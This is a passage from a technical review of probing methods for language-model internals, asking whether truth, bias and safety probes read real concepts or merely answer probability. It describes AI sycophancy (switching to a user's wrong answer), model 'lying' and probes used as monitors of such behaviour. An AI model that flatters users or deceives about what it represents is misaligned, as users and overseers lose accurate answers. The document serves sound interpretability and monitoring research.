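A probe that only repeated the model's output would never disagree with it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied these disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It used yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, true and false claims from CREAK, and SciQ questions reduced to the correct answer and one wrong one. The table shows how often the output and the probe were right.

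| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Other researchers had taken such gaps as a sign that models "lie", meaning that they represent the right answer and give a different one. On BoolQ and SciQ, Liu and colleagues rarely found the probe confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure. CREAK had more cases that looked like lying, but the probe also made many errors there.

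Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

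The CREAK result leaves open whether the probe follows answer mass. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", which is close to how Yu and colleagues measure mass from option letters. GPT-J's output was at chance by this measure, while the probe was right 71% of the time. But a model that always prefers "true" will also score about 50%, even if it prefers "true" far more strongly for true claims, much as Villuri and colleagues' smallest model did with "yes". A trained probe can learn to correct for a constant preference, so it could follow mass and still be more accurate than the output.

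Combining the probe and the output gives somewhat better evidence that they differ. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. The probe and the output therefore don't make all the same mistakes. They might contain different information, but averaging two noisy measures of the same quantity can also improve accuracy.

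### Probes against the most confident outputs

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters whether claims were true and recorded the probability of "yes". For each model and dataset, they kept the half of the claims on which this probability was furthest from 0.5. They then compared how well a probe and the probability of "yes" separated true from false claims, using AUC, which doesn't depend on a fixed cut-off. A constant preference for "yes" doesn't affect the AUC on a fixed set of claims because it doesn't change their order.

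The table shows the probe's median lead. The task in RTE is to judge whether one text implies another, and in IMDB whether a film review is positive or negative. The last row covers simple affirmative statements, mostly from Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Lead of difference-of-means probe | Lead of logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
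| RTE | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Simple statements | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

On TruthfulQA, both kinds of probe beat the model's output in all 15 models. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that probes are most useful where models are often confidently wrong. A probe that merely repeated the output would be useless there, so this is a demanding test. It also covers far more models than the earlier studies.

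How they chose the claims may exaggerate the probe's lead, though. Gorbett and colleagues report that many of their models are biased towards "yes". If a model gives "yes" a probability above 0.5 for every claim, the half furthest from 0.5 is the half with the highest probability of "yes". Keeping only that half removes the claims the model rated lowest, many of which are false, and so removes much of what made its output informative. This is less of a problem for the probe, because the selection is based on the output's scores. Comparing the probe and the output on all the claims would avoid this.

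Some of the probes' largest leads over model outputs also seem to reflect problems with the output format. On simple statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", the logistic probe beat the output of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model by 0.45, though a model of that size can surely answer most of these correctly. The researchers prompted every model without its usual chat format, which may have made the "yes" probability a poor guide to what the model would normally answer. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the leads were only 0.02 on the simple statements, and 0.03 and 0.06 on TruthfulQA.

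The probability of "yes" is also a form of self-judgement. Each TruthfulQA claim pairs a question with a proposed answer, and the model judges whether the answer fits the question. The comparison therefore shows that these probes don't just copy P(True) as measured with one prompt, but it doesn't measure how often the model would give that answer when asked the question. The probes were also trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, so they could use the same wording cues as Cho and colleagues' probes.

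### Features for errors and for uncertainty

Patel and colleagues looked for separate features inside the model rather than comparing a probe with the output. Using MMLU questions, they searched for features linked to confident errors and for features that were more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones. They put features that passed both tests in a mixed group.

The last two columns show how many features stayed in their group when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters.

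| Feature is linked to | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama features kept | Gemma features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Errors only | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Both | 102 | 934 | 90.2% | 63.1% |

Setting features to zero affected the three groups differently. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points. Of the 137 error features tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when removed, and the average change was −0.03 points. Removing 55 mixed features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Removing random features had almost no effect on either.

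Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that models encode uncertainty and correctness separately, but the error features support that only weakly. A classifier using only these features predicted correctness barely better than chance. The researchers also tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, which can produce 25 to 50 false positives for every thousand features with no real link to errors. Few of the error features stayed in their group under the median split.

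The best feature-based predictor used three mixed features in layer 18 of Llama. It predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 achieved by the entropy of the model's output alone. If the model declined to answer whenever these features indicated a likely error, its accuracy could rise from 62% to 81% while it still answered 53% of the questions. The features are useful in practice, but these results give no reason to think they contain anything beyond the model's uncertainty.

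Removing the mixed features also affected the model much as sharpening would. Entropy fell by 75% while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, so the model became much more certain but got about the same share of answers right.

Entropy is a much better substitute for concentration than for answer mass, because entropy and concentration both summarise the same distribution over options. The study therefore partly controls for concentration, although confident errors may still have had somewhat higher entropy than confident correct answers within the same quarter. It provides little evidence about answer mass, because Patel and colleagues recorded activations before the model answered. Their search could also have missed a real correctness signal. They kept only features that were more active on errors, which excludes any that mark correct answers, and they examined features one at a time, while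 a linear probe can combine thousands of weak ones.

### A signal during the reasoning

A probe can also read the activations after the model starts reasoning but before it reaches an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports such a test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model worked on synthetic logic problems, and a probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same 48 tokens.

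Most of this lead disappeared in a second test with 1,164 harder questions. The baseline now included six facts about each question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. It scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. As with the probes that read only the question, much of the apparent information about the coming answer could be information about how hard the question is.

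In 73 pairs of responses, where each pair answered the same question and only one response was right, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Concentration can't explain this result, because both responses in a pair come from the same distribution over answers.

Answer mass could still explain the probe's result. After 48 tokens, the two responses may already be heading towards different answers, and the probe might give a higher score to the one heading towards the model's usual answer. A simpler possibility is that the probe mainly detects responses that rush to a conclusion. In most pairs, the wrong response stated its answer earlier, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. A text classifier given only the words did about as well as the probe. On GSM8K, the probe chose the right response in 53% of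 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

This study also has the only baseline here that estimates answer mass by sampling. The researcher measured how far the answers agreed across several complete responses to a question, and used this to decide when the model should abstain. Adding the early probe to that baseline brought no measurable improvement, as one would expect if the probe only gave an early estimate of how the model's answers are distributed. This is a weak test of the wider claim, because the probe read only the start of the reasoning while the baseline used several finished answers. Yu and colleagues' wrong-only probes, like most of the truth probes, read the end of an answer, and none of these studies compares a probe at that point with agreement among samples.

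## Whether one direction serves correctness, bias and safety

Yu and colleagues found similar patterns on benchmarks named for correctness, bias and safety, which might suggest that a single credence direction lies behind all three. Their formal hypothesis implies this for answer mass, because all three benchmarks get their masses from option letters, so the same w_A should work on all of them.

Yu and colleagues do not test whether one direction serves correctness, bias and safety. They train and test each probe within a single dataset, and they build a separate steering vector for each dataset and add it at a different layer. Their results could look the same even if each benchmark had its own direction for mass, at right angles to the others. To test for a shared direction, they would have to train a probe on ARC-Challenge masses and apply it unchanged to BBQ and SafetyBench. Even if that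 worked, it would only show transfer between three kinds of exam question, because a positive label means a correct answer in all three.

### Transfer between question sets

The closest evidence comes from probes trained on correctness. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and used a language model to judge the answers. For each dataset they trained a probe on the activation at the token that ends the answer and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or maths. The cosine similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7, but for most pairs of probes it was below 0.5. In *Language Models Know More Than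 They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) had also found that such probes generalise only between tasks that need similar skills.

Poor transfer makes these probes risky as monitors. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of tests. They accepted only 52% of the right answers.

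However, this tests the answer-basin hypothesis only indirectly. Each question contributes one answer, so the probes compare answers to different questions, whereas w_A only has to order answers to the same question.

Correctness labels can also produce different directions on two benchmarks that share the same underlying components. In the simple model used for the earlier experiments, a correctness direction is G·u + c·t, where G·u is the mass component and c·t is the correctness component. G is large on ARC-Challenge, where models usually favour the right answer, and may be close to 0 on TruthfulQA, where they often don't. If u and t are the same on both benchmarks, with c = 1 on both, G = 2 on ARC-Challenge and G = 0 on TruthfulQA, the cosine between the two correctness directions is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. A larger G on ARC-Challenge would make it smaller still.

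Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported low cosines of this kind in *Correctness Is a Direction*. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine between the ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA directions was at most about 0.30. In the three smallest models, the ARC-Challenge direction beat text likelihood on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, while a direction built from TruthfulQA itself beat it by 38 to 45. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe had also transferred poorly the other way. These results count against a single correctness direction but are compatible with a shared direction for mass. Probes trained on mass rankings, such as Yu and colleagues' wrong-only probes, would be a much better test of that shared direction.

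### Transfer to harder and dishonest statements

Two other studies used more controlled data. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, wrote true and false statements that take different amounts of work to check. Some give the location of one city, some give the number of cities in a list that are in a given country, and others are sums. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, covered definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth, and also built two datasets on dishonesty.

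- **Sycophantic answers:** the model answered a science or maths question, then answered it again after a user who claimed expertise proposed an answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as lying, and keeping the original answer counted as honest.
- **Inverted expectations:** a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a false statement counted as honest and a true one as a lie.

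The first three rows of the table are from Poulis and colleagues, who mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, and the rest are from Ying and colleagues, who mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Where a city is | Where a city is not (layers 4–10) | about 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
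| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic answers, inverted expectations | about 0.55 |
| Inverted expectations | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes for each of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, and the failure on negated statements disappeared in the middle layers. The five kinds clearly share some structure, at least for simple statements, and it extends from arithmetic to geography.

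The sycophancy result is roughly what a probe for answer mass would produce. Whether or not the model switched, it gave the answer it favoured at that moment, so switched and unswitched answers should both have fairly high mass and get similar scores. If the first answer shows what the model believes, a belief probe should score the switched answers lower. But the probes were trained on plain statements and may have failed on a conversation about a multiple-choice question.

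Inverted expectations, under which true statements count as lies, separate the possibilities more clearly. A probe that tracked literal truth would score true statements higher, so its AUC would be close to 0. If the model follows the prompt, it is more likely to write false statements, so a probe that tracked answer mass would have an AUC close to 1. The observed AUC was about 0.55, which fits neither. In the reverse test, the probe trained on inverted expectations ranked ordinary false statements above true ones 72% of the time. It had therefore partly learned to detect falsehood, because a probe that tracked answer mass should have ranked true statements higher once the prompt was gone. Ying and colleagues did not measure answer mass, so it isn't certain that the prompt changed which statements the model was more likely to write.

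The counting result might also be evidence against a single credence direction. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached an AUC of 0.82 on them, so the activations contained information about the answer, but mostly along a different direction from the one for the two-city lists. If the model had classified each statement as true or false, a probe along a shared credence direction should have detected that classification for both list lengths. However, Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse what the model would have answered, so it may not have classified the statements with longer lists.

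The direction a probe finds also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues added a question before each statement asking whether it was correct, the probes for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those trained without the question, and transfer from one-operation sums to simple city statements rose to 1.0. Perhaps the question makes the model represent a yes or no answer in advance, which would look the same whatever the subject. A direction that transfers perfectly between subjects may therefore represent the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth of the statement.

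Training and scale also affect these results. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Yu and colleagues' main experiments use base models, so a direction they found might transfer less well after chat training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models, so greater scale might counteract this effect.

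### Why one probe can work everywhere without a shared direction

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probes. They conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on one dataset usually fails to find them. They hypothesize that general directions coexist with specific ones, which would explain why probes transfer well in some studies and not in others.

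But a probe can succeed on every dataset it was trained on even if the datasets have nothing in common. Suppose that true and false statements differ along e₁ in the first dataset, e₂ in the second and e₃ in the third, with all three directions at right angles and of length 1. The sum w = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ then satisfies

w·e₁ = w·e₂ = w·e₃ = 1

so w separates true from false in all three.

The same is true of answer mass. If ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench each had their own direction for mass, the sum of the three could satisfy Yu and colleagues' inequality on all of them. The formal hypothesis could therefore hold across the three benchmarks even if the model had no common representation of credence. Supporting the stronger claim that such a representation exists requires a probe that works on a dataset left out of its training.

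Azizian and colleagues ran this kind of test for correctness, and performance dropped substantially on every dataset they left out. Even the best weighted sum of the other six datasets' directions did worse than a probe trained on the left-out dataset. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, as one would expect if the directions had little in common.

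Low cosines alone would be weaker evidence, because different directions can rank examples alike, as Lu and colleagues' two judgement directions did. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(w, w′) = wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test data. For example, the directions w = (1, 3) and w′ = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the weighted cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83, because nearly all the differences between examples lie in the first dimension, where the two directions agree. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Any comparison of directions for correctness,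 bias and safety should therefore use the weighted cosine or measure transfer directly.

Steering experiments give little support for a single general direction. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong answer borrowed from a similar question. They measured how much steering changed the correct answer's lead in log-probability over the wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset raised the lead by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The specific directions had the most effect, about 0.10, on the tenth of questions where the correct answer was already furthest ahead. They had very little effect on the tenth where the correct answer did worst, which includes the questions where the wrong answer was ahead.

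A vector that strengthens whichever answer is ahead should help the correct answer most when that answer already has a large lead, as happened here. It should also hurt the correct answer when that answer trails, but this did not happen. However, a borrowed wrong answer will rarely be far ahead, so the test contains few strong conflict pairs.

### Which bias and safety probes compare answers

Answer mass can confound a probe only if the probe compares two answers to a question and the rule φ can sort the replies into answers. Many probes for bias and safety don't compare two answers. The table shows how these conditions apply to several kinds of probe.

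| What the probe separates | What researchers compare | Can answer mass order the cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Right from wrong options in BBQ or SafetyBench | Two answers to one question | Yes |
| Harmful from harmless requests | Two requests, before any reply | No |
| Refusals from compliant replies | Two replies to one request | Yes, if φ sorts replies into refusing and complying |
| Stereotyped from neutral free text | Two replies to an open prompt | Only if φ can group the replies reliably |
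| Texts about women from texts about men | Two texts with no question | No |

The way researchers build refusal directions makes it easy to confuse harmfulness with refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, the refusal direction is the average last-token activation for 450 harmful prompts minus the average for 450 harmless ones. A chat model will refuse most of the harmful prompts and comply with most of the harmless ones, so the difference mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's tendency to refuse. It probably also reflects topic and style, since the two sets come from different datasets.

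Neither part of the answer-basin hypothesis about reading activations explains this direction. The comparison takes place before any reply, so w_A doesn't apply. Concentration can't separate the two groups either. Suppose that the model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.98 and harmless ones with probability 0.02. With refusal and compliance as the only two answers, the concentration is

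0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.961

for both kinds of request. A direction that followed only concentration would give them the same score.

One could extend the hypothesis by adding a direction that tracks, across requests, the probability mass on one particular answer, refusal. This is plausible, since the model is about to produce that answer, but it would be a new claim. Testing it would require harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. A probe for harmfulness should score the accepted harmful requests higher, while a probe for the coming refusal should score the refused harmless ones higher. Safety probes that score answers may reverse when labels and answer mass conflict, but without such test cases we can't assume that a filter for harmful requests would do the same.

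The hypothesis applies even less to many probes for social bias. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies probes that detect a demographic attribute of a text, such as those that separate "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor". These texts contain no question, so there is no answer mass to confuse with bias. The probes are instead weak when many texts don't mention the attribute. Their AUC is about 1.0 when every text mentions it, but falls to 0.70 in the paper's example of a corpus where about seven in ten sentences don't.

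Hai and Li derive how high the AUC can go. If a fraction α of texts mention the attribute and the two groups are perfectly separated, their formula reduces to

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

With α = 0.3, the maximum score is 0.755. The remaining errors come from pairs in which neither text mentions the attribute, so a probe can only guess. A score of 0.70 could therefore come from a model that separates the two groups almost perfectly. Neither score shows whether the model makes stereotyped judgements, because a model has to represent "he" and "she" differently to understand the sentence.

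BBQ comes closer to measuring such judgements, but only in its ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. If a model puts most of its probability mass on the stereotyped person there, that mass is a measure of its bias, and a probe that followed mass would favour the biased answer. Yu and colleagues used the disambiguated questions, so their results don't cover this case.

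### Directions for following a misleading cue

In another kind of bias, a misleading cue in the prompt changes the model's answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies seven such cues in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cues include a user's guess, an irrelevant fact, wrongly answered examples and a fake earlier reply from the model.

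The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. They labelled a case "flipped" if the model switched to the option suggested by the cue, and "resisted" if it stayed with the correct one. For each cue, they subtracted the average activation for resisted cases from the average for flipped ones, using the last token before the answer. On datasets left out of training, the resulting directions separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. The researchers then subtracted the direction while the model ran, at a strength that left at least 90% of correct answers unchanged. This restored the correct answer in 7–20% of flipped cases, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

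These questions have listed options, so the model has a distribution over answers. The labels depend directly on that distribution, because "flipped" means that the cue's option has become the model's most probable answer. A probe could therefore score well without representing anything about cues or social pressure. For instance, if the model is less sure of its answer when it flips, the probe might detect that the distribution is less concentrated.

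If concentration were the whole explanation, though, the same direction should work for every cue. The directions for different cues overlapped strongly in Qwen, but less in Gemma and Mistral, and not significantly in Llama or OLMo. In Llama, the direction for a user's guess pointed partly away from the one for a fake earlier reply, although both cues just suggest an answer. This is some of the better evidence against the idea that a single direction underlies every kind of bias probe.

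The restored answers also show that steering did more than sharpen the distribution, though it may have changed answers only where the options were nearly tied, as Sadeghi and Becker suggest for their own corrections. Neither this result nor Cho and colleagues' steering results contradict Yu and colleagues' claim, which covers only vectors that point towards greater mass.

Most of this susceptibility appears to come from later training. Four of the five base models flipped between 0.2% and 4% as many answers as their instruction-tuned versions. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, which is one of the four models in Yu and colleagues' main experiments, flipped about one and a half times as many answers as its instruction-tuned version.

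### When a bias probe detects instructions

A probe for bias can also fail by detecting the wording of the prompt, whatever answer the model favours. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions behind several families of bias, including errors of judgement, social stereotypes and a preference for the first option in a list. If only one of the two prompts being compared contains an instruction about bias, a probe can separate them by detecting the instruction. Huang and colleagues warn that this signal would dominate their probes unless it was controlled for.

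To fix this, they put similar guidance in both prompts. For social bias, one version tells the model that demographic information is often a useful cue to how people behave, and the other tells it that this information does not reliably predict behaviour. Probes then distinguished the two versions with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

This rules out a probe that only checks whether an instruction is present, but the two versions give opposite advice, so a probe could reach the same accuracy by detecting which advice the model received, even if the model ignored it. Because the label comes from the prompt rather than the answer, the probing result doesn't show that the model was biased in one condition and unbiased in the other. Answer mass is a less likely confounder here because it differs between the conditions only to the extent that the advice changes the model's answers.

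Steering with these directions reduced the share of biased responses by 26–32%. A vector that represented only the advice to distrust stereotypes could achieve some of this, since steering with it may work much like giving the model that advice. But in the researchers' earlier tests, prompts meant to reduce bias made errors of judgement slightly worse, lowering accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Strong steering in early layers could reduce those errors, so the vector may represent more than the advice.

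## How to test whether a probe reads a concept

A dissociation test uses cases where two explanations of a probe predict opposite results. Yu and colleagues used one to test correctness against answer mass, and Lu used one to test correctness against self-judgement. The same method works for other rival explanations, such as prompt format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined probes that supposedly show whether a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Evaluation prompts usually have a standard benchmark format, and the probes depended heavily on that format.

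### What control tasks detect

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed another possible explanation for a probe's accuracy, memorisation. They trained probes to tag each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising them, so Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

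A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about the model.

A probe for answer mass could easily pass this test because it doesn't need to memorise. Belinkov (2021) adds in the review *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

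Control tasks are more useful when researchers design them to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so these probes could use position but nothing else about a state. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

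To control for answer mass, one could shuffle the labels "correct" and "wrong" among answers with similar masses and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. The control probe could still learn that answers with more mass are usually correct. If the real probe did better, it would have to be using something other than mass, or the small differences in mass that remain within each group.

### The procedure

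A dissociation test for a correctness probe has five steps.

1. Name the rival precisely. "Confidence" is too vague, because its measures can move apart, as they did in Tran's conversations.
2. Measure the rival for every answer, if possible with the prompt that produces the activations. Set aside pairs that are too close to order reliably.
3. Cross the rival with the label, as Lu did for self-judgement. For answer mass, this sorts the questions into aligned and conflict pairs.
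4. Train the probe on one set of questions, and choose its layer and other settings without looking at the test questions.
5. Freeze the probe and score it on new questions, with separate results for aligned and conflict pairs.

To find out what an ordinary probe reads, researchers should train it on the usual mix of pairs. Yu and colleagues changed this mix in training but reported a single accuracy across all test questions, so their results don't show how often an ordinary probe picks the correct answer when the model favours the wrong one.

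### A worked example

Suppose the test set has 1,000 questions with two answers each. The model assigns more probability to the correct answer on 800 questions and to the wrong answer on the other 200. The table shows how many questions different probes would get right.

| What the probe does | Aligned pairs (800) | Conflict pairs (200) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the answer with more mass | 800 | 0 | 80% |
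| Is right 80% of the time, whatever the masses | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| Picks the answer with more mass 80% of the time | 640 | 40 | 68% |
| Guesses | 400 | 100 | 50% |
| Always picks the answer with less mass | 0 | 200 | 20% |

The first two probes have the same overall accuracy, but one gets none of the conflict pairs right and the other gets about 160.

The third probe is a more realistic version of the first. Yu and colleagues' mass probes misordered some pairs, so even a probe that reads only mass would probably get some conflict pairs right. The aligned pairs matter too, because the last probe gets every conflict pair right without representing correctness. Klein (2026) gives the same warning in *Decodability Is Not Validity*.

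A score of about 100 on the conflict pairs could mean that the probe is performing at chance or that it combines mass with a real correctness signal. Only in the second case would the probe do better on pairs with small mass gaps than on pairs with large ones.

Klein found that real probes with equal accuracy can differ this much. One experiment used probes for whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then used reviews that people had edited to change only the opinion of the food. In Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although all the probes were statistically equivalent in AUC.

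Klein also tested ways to reduce this dependence. Choosing the probe that did best on conflict reviews, instead of on all reviews, lowered the average shift from 69% to 54% and reduced AUC by about 0.01. Changing the training data helped more. When opinions of food and service agreed only half the time in training, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Balancing aligned and conflict pairs in training is therefore worth trying for a correctness probe.

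### Checks against other explanations

Conflict pairs test only the rival that defines them. Other checks can exclude further explanations.

| Check | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Compare two wrong answers with unequal masses | The probe responds only to the label |
| Remove the rival from the scores by regression | The measured rival accounts for the whole result |
| Re-encode the answers with new letters or words | The probe follows particular answer symbols |
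| Apply the frozen probe to another dataset | The probe relies on cues found only in the first dataset |
| Try random directions | Almost any direction would do as well |
| Train on shuffled labels | The fitting method or the balance of labels produces the result |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The activations add nothing to the wording |

The comparison of wrong answers is a special case of a measure that Klein calls leakage. It captures how well the score predicts the rival when the label stays the same:

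leakage = ½(|AUC₁ − 0.5| + |AUC₀ − 0.5|)

AUC₁ measures how well the score separates high-mass from low-mass correct answers, and AUC₀ does the same for wrong answers. If these are 0.7 and 0.8, the leakage is 0.25. A probe that responded only to the label would have a leakage of 0.

A probe that transfers may still be reading answer mass, because a direction that tracks answer mass could transfer too. A text-only classifier can be very simple. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used one based on sequences of three to five characters from the text. If such a classifier performs as well as the probe, the researcher has little reason to think the probe needs the model's activations.

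Random directions and shuffled labels aren't interchangeable as controls for a probe direction built from class means. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both and compares the real result with the spread of each. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.70 and both controls average 0.50. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for random directions and 0.15 for shuffled labels, the probe is four standard deviations above the random directions but only 1.3 above the shuffled labels. Shuffled labels can easily produce a wider spread because the averages of two random groups of activations differ most in the dimensions where activations vary most.

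A stronger check changes the rival variable while the truth stays fixed, as Klein did with the reviews. For answer mass, a researcher could add a misleading hint that makes the model favour another answer. The probe's ranking should then change if it reads answer mass, but not if it reads correctness. The researcher would have to remeasure the masses to confirm that the hint worked.

### What regression leaves behind

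Researchers can use regression to control for a rival explanation, such as the model's confidence. They predict the probe's score from a measure of the rival and keep only the residual. If the residual still separates correct from wrong answers, the probe may be reading something beyond the rival, but noise in the measure can produce the same result on its own.

Suppose that a probe reads only mass, so its score is s = βg, where g is the true log-mass contrast. The researcher measures g + e, where e is random noise, and a share r of the variance in these measurements is real. On average, regression finds a slope of rβ and leaves

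βg − rβ(g + e) = (1 − r)βg − rβe

With r = 0.8, a fifth of the mass signal remains. Since correct answers tend to have more mass, the remainder will still be higher for them, and a probe that reads only mass will appear to contain a correctness signal. Taking more samples per question raises r and shrinks this error, but it can't remove the effect of a rival variable that nobody measured.

Regression can also remove too much. Mass and correctness are correlated, so regressing on mass alone removes part of any real correctness signal. Including both the correctness label and mass in the same regression avoids this, though noise is still a problem.

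Some researchers instead train a probe for the rival and remove its direction from the activations, which is riskier. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use correlated features even when the features of its own concept allow perfect accuracy. Adding a correlated feature can widen the margin between the two classes, and many training methods favour wide margins. A probe for mass may therefore point partly towards correctness, and removing its direction would damage both signals. If a correctness probe then fails, this is poor evidence that it had been reading mass.

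### What can mislead on conflict pairs

Wrong answer keys are the most serious problem, because they are concentrated in the conflict pairs in testing as well as in training. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the model favours the true answer on all 30. Those 30 make up 15% of the 200 conflict pairs. A probe that always follows mass would still score 0, but a probe that always finds the true answer would score only 170 out of 200. The probe that is right 80% of the time would score about 142 instead of 160, because it would get 136 of the 170 correctly keyed questions right and agree with the key on only 6 of the other 30.

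Errors in the answer key therefore make a correctness probe look more like a mass probe. With only 200 conflict pairs, people can check all of their labels and a sample of the aligned pairs. A second language model is a poor substitute for human checkers because it may make the same mistakes as the first. When Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim about 13% of the time.

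Results on the conflict pairs are also less precise because there are few of them. For a probe that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 questions and 2.8 points on 200. With 200 conflict pairs, the probe would usually get between 149 and 171 right, which is easy to distinguish from guessing. With 20, it would usually get about 13 to 19 right and a guessing probe about 6 to 14, so the ranges overlap.

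Conflict pairs are harder to find with better models. If a model favours the correct answer 95% of the time, a researcher needs 4,000 questions to find 200 conflict pairs. Related questions also carry less information than independent ones, so Yu and colleagues resampled whole groups of questions with a shared context to estimate the uncertainty in their steering results, and Lu kept all the answers to a question together.

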